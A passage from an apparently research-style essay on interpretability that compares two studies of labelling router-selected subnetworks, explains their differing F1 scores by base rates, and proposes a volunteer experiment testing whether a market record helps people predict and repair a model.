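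Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that subnetworks specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They warn that a subnetwork may output almost nothing even when the router selects it. They therefore found the text where each subnetwork changed the model's internal state the most, and had a language model write a one-sentence label based on it. To check the labels, they wrote new sentences that should activate a given subnetwork. On these sentences, that subnetwork was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other subnetworks, the router left it out 80% of the time.

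The two results conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on the strongest activations, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used any text the router had sent to the subnetwork, with 15 positive examples in every 100, so always answering "active" would score only 0.26. The impact-based labels scored 0.31 and 0.38 for the two models, and Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions scored 0.60 and 0.49. A subnetwork may well have one prominent function and many minor ones, in which case a label for the prominent function would be accurate where the subnetwork matters most but wrong about much of what it does.

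Components in a market could have the same problem. A component that earns money on both medical and legal questions may use entirely different computations for them, but its balance combines the earnings from both. Splitting the balance by subject would help if the observer already knows which subjects to separate.

### Testing whether the record helps

Both router studies judge an explanation by whether it predicts behavior on text that wasn't used to write the explanation. The same standard would work for markets. Four groups of volunteers would see the forecasts of one system. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also get the full record of trades and balances, the third would get a record from an unrelated question, and the fourth would get the components' reports and weights from an ordinary weighted average.

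All participants would then predict the system's output on new cases and say how a forecast would change if a particular component were removed. The record from an unrelated question is included as a control because people may feel they understand a system better after seeing any plausible detail. The weighted average is the more demanding comparison, since it already shows each component's prediction and how much weight it received.

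To test correction, the experimenters could plant a fault, such as the agent that always bets against the right answer. Volunteers would choose a component to remove or retrain, and the experimenters would then measure the system's accuracy on cases the volunteers had not seen. The market would be useful as an explanation if volunteers given its record repaired the system more often than volunteers given the weighted average, in the same amount of time.
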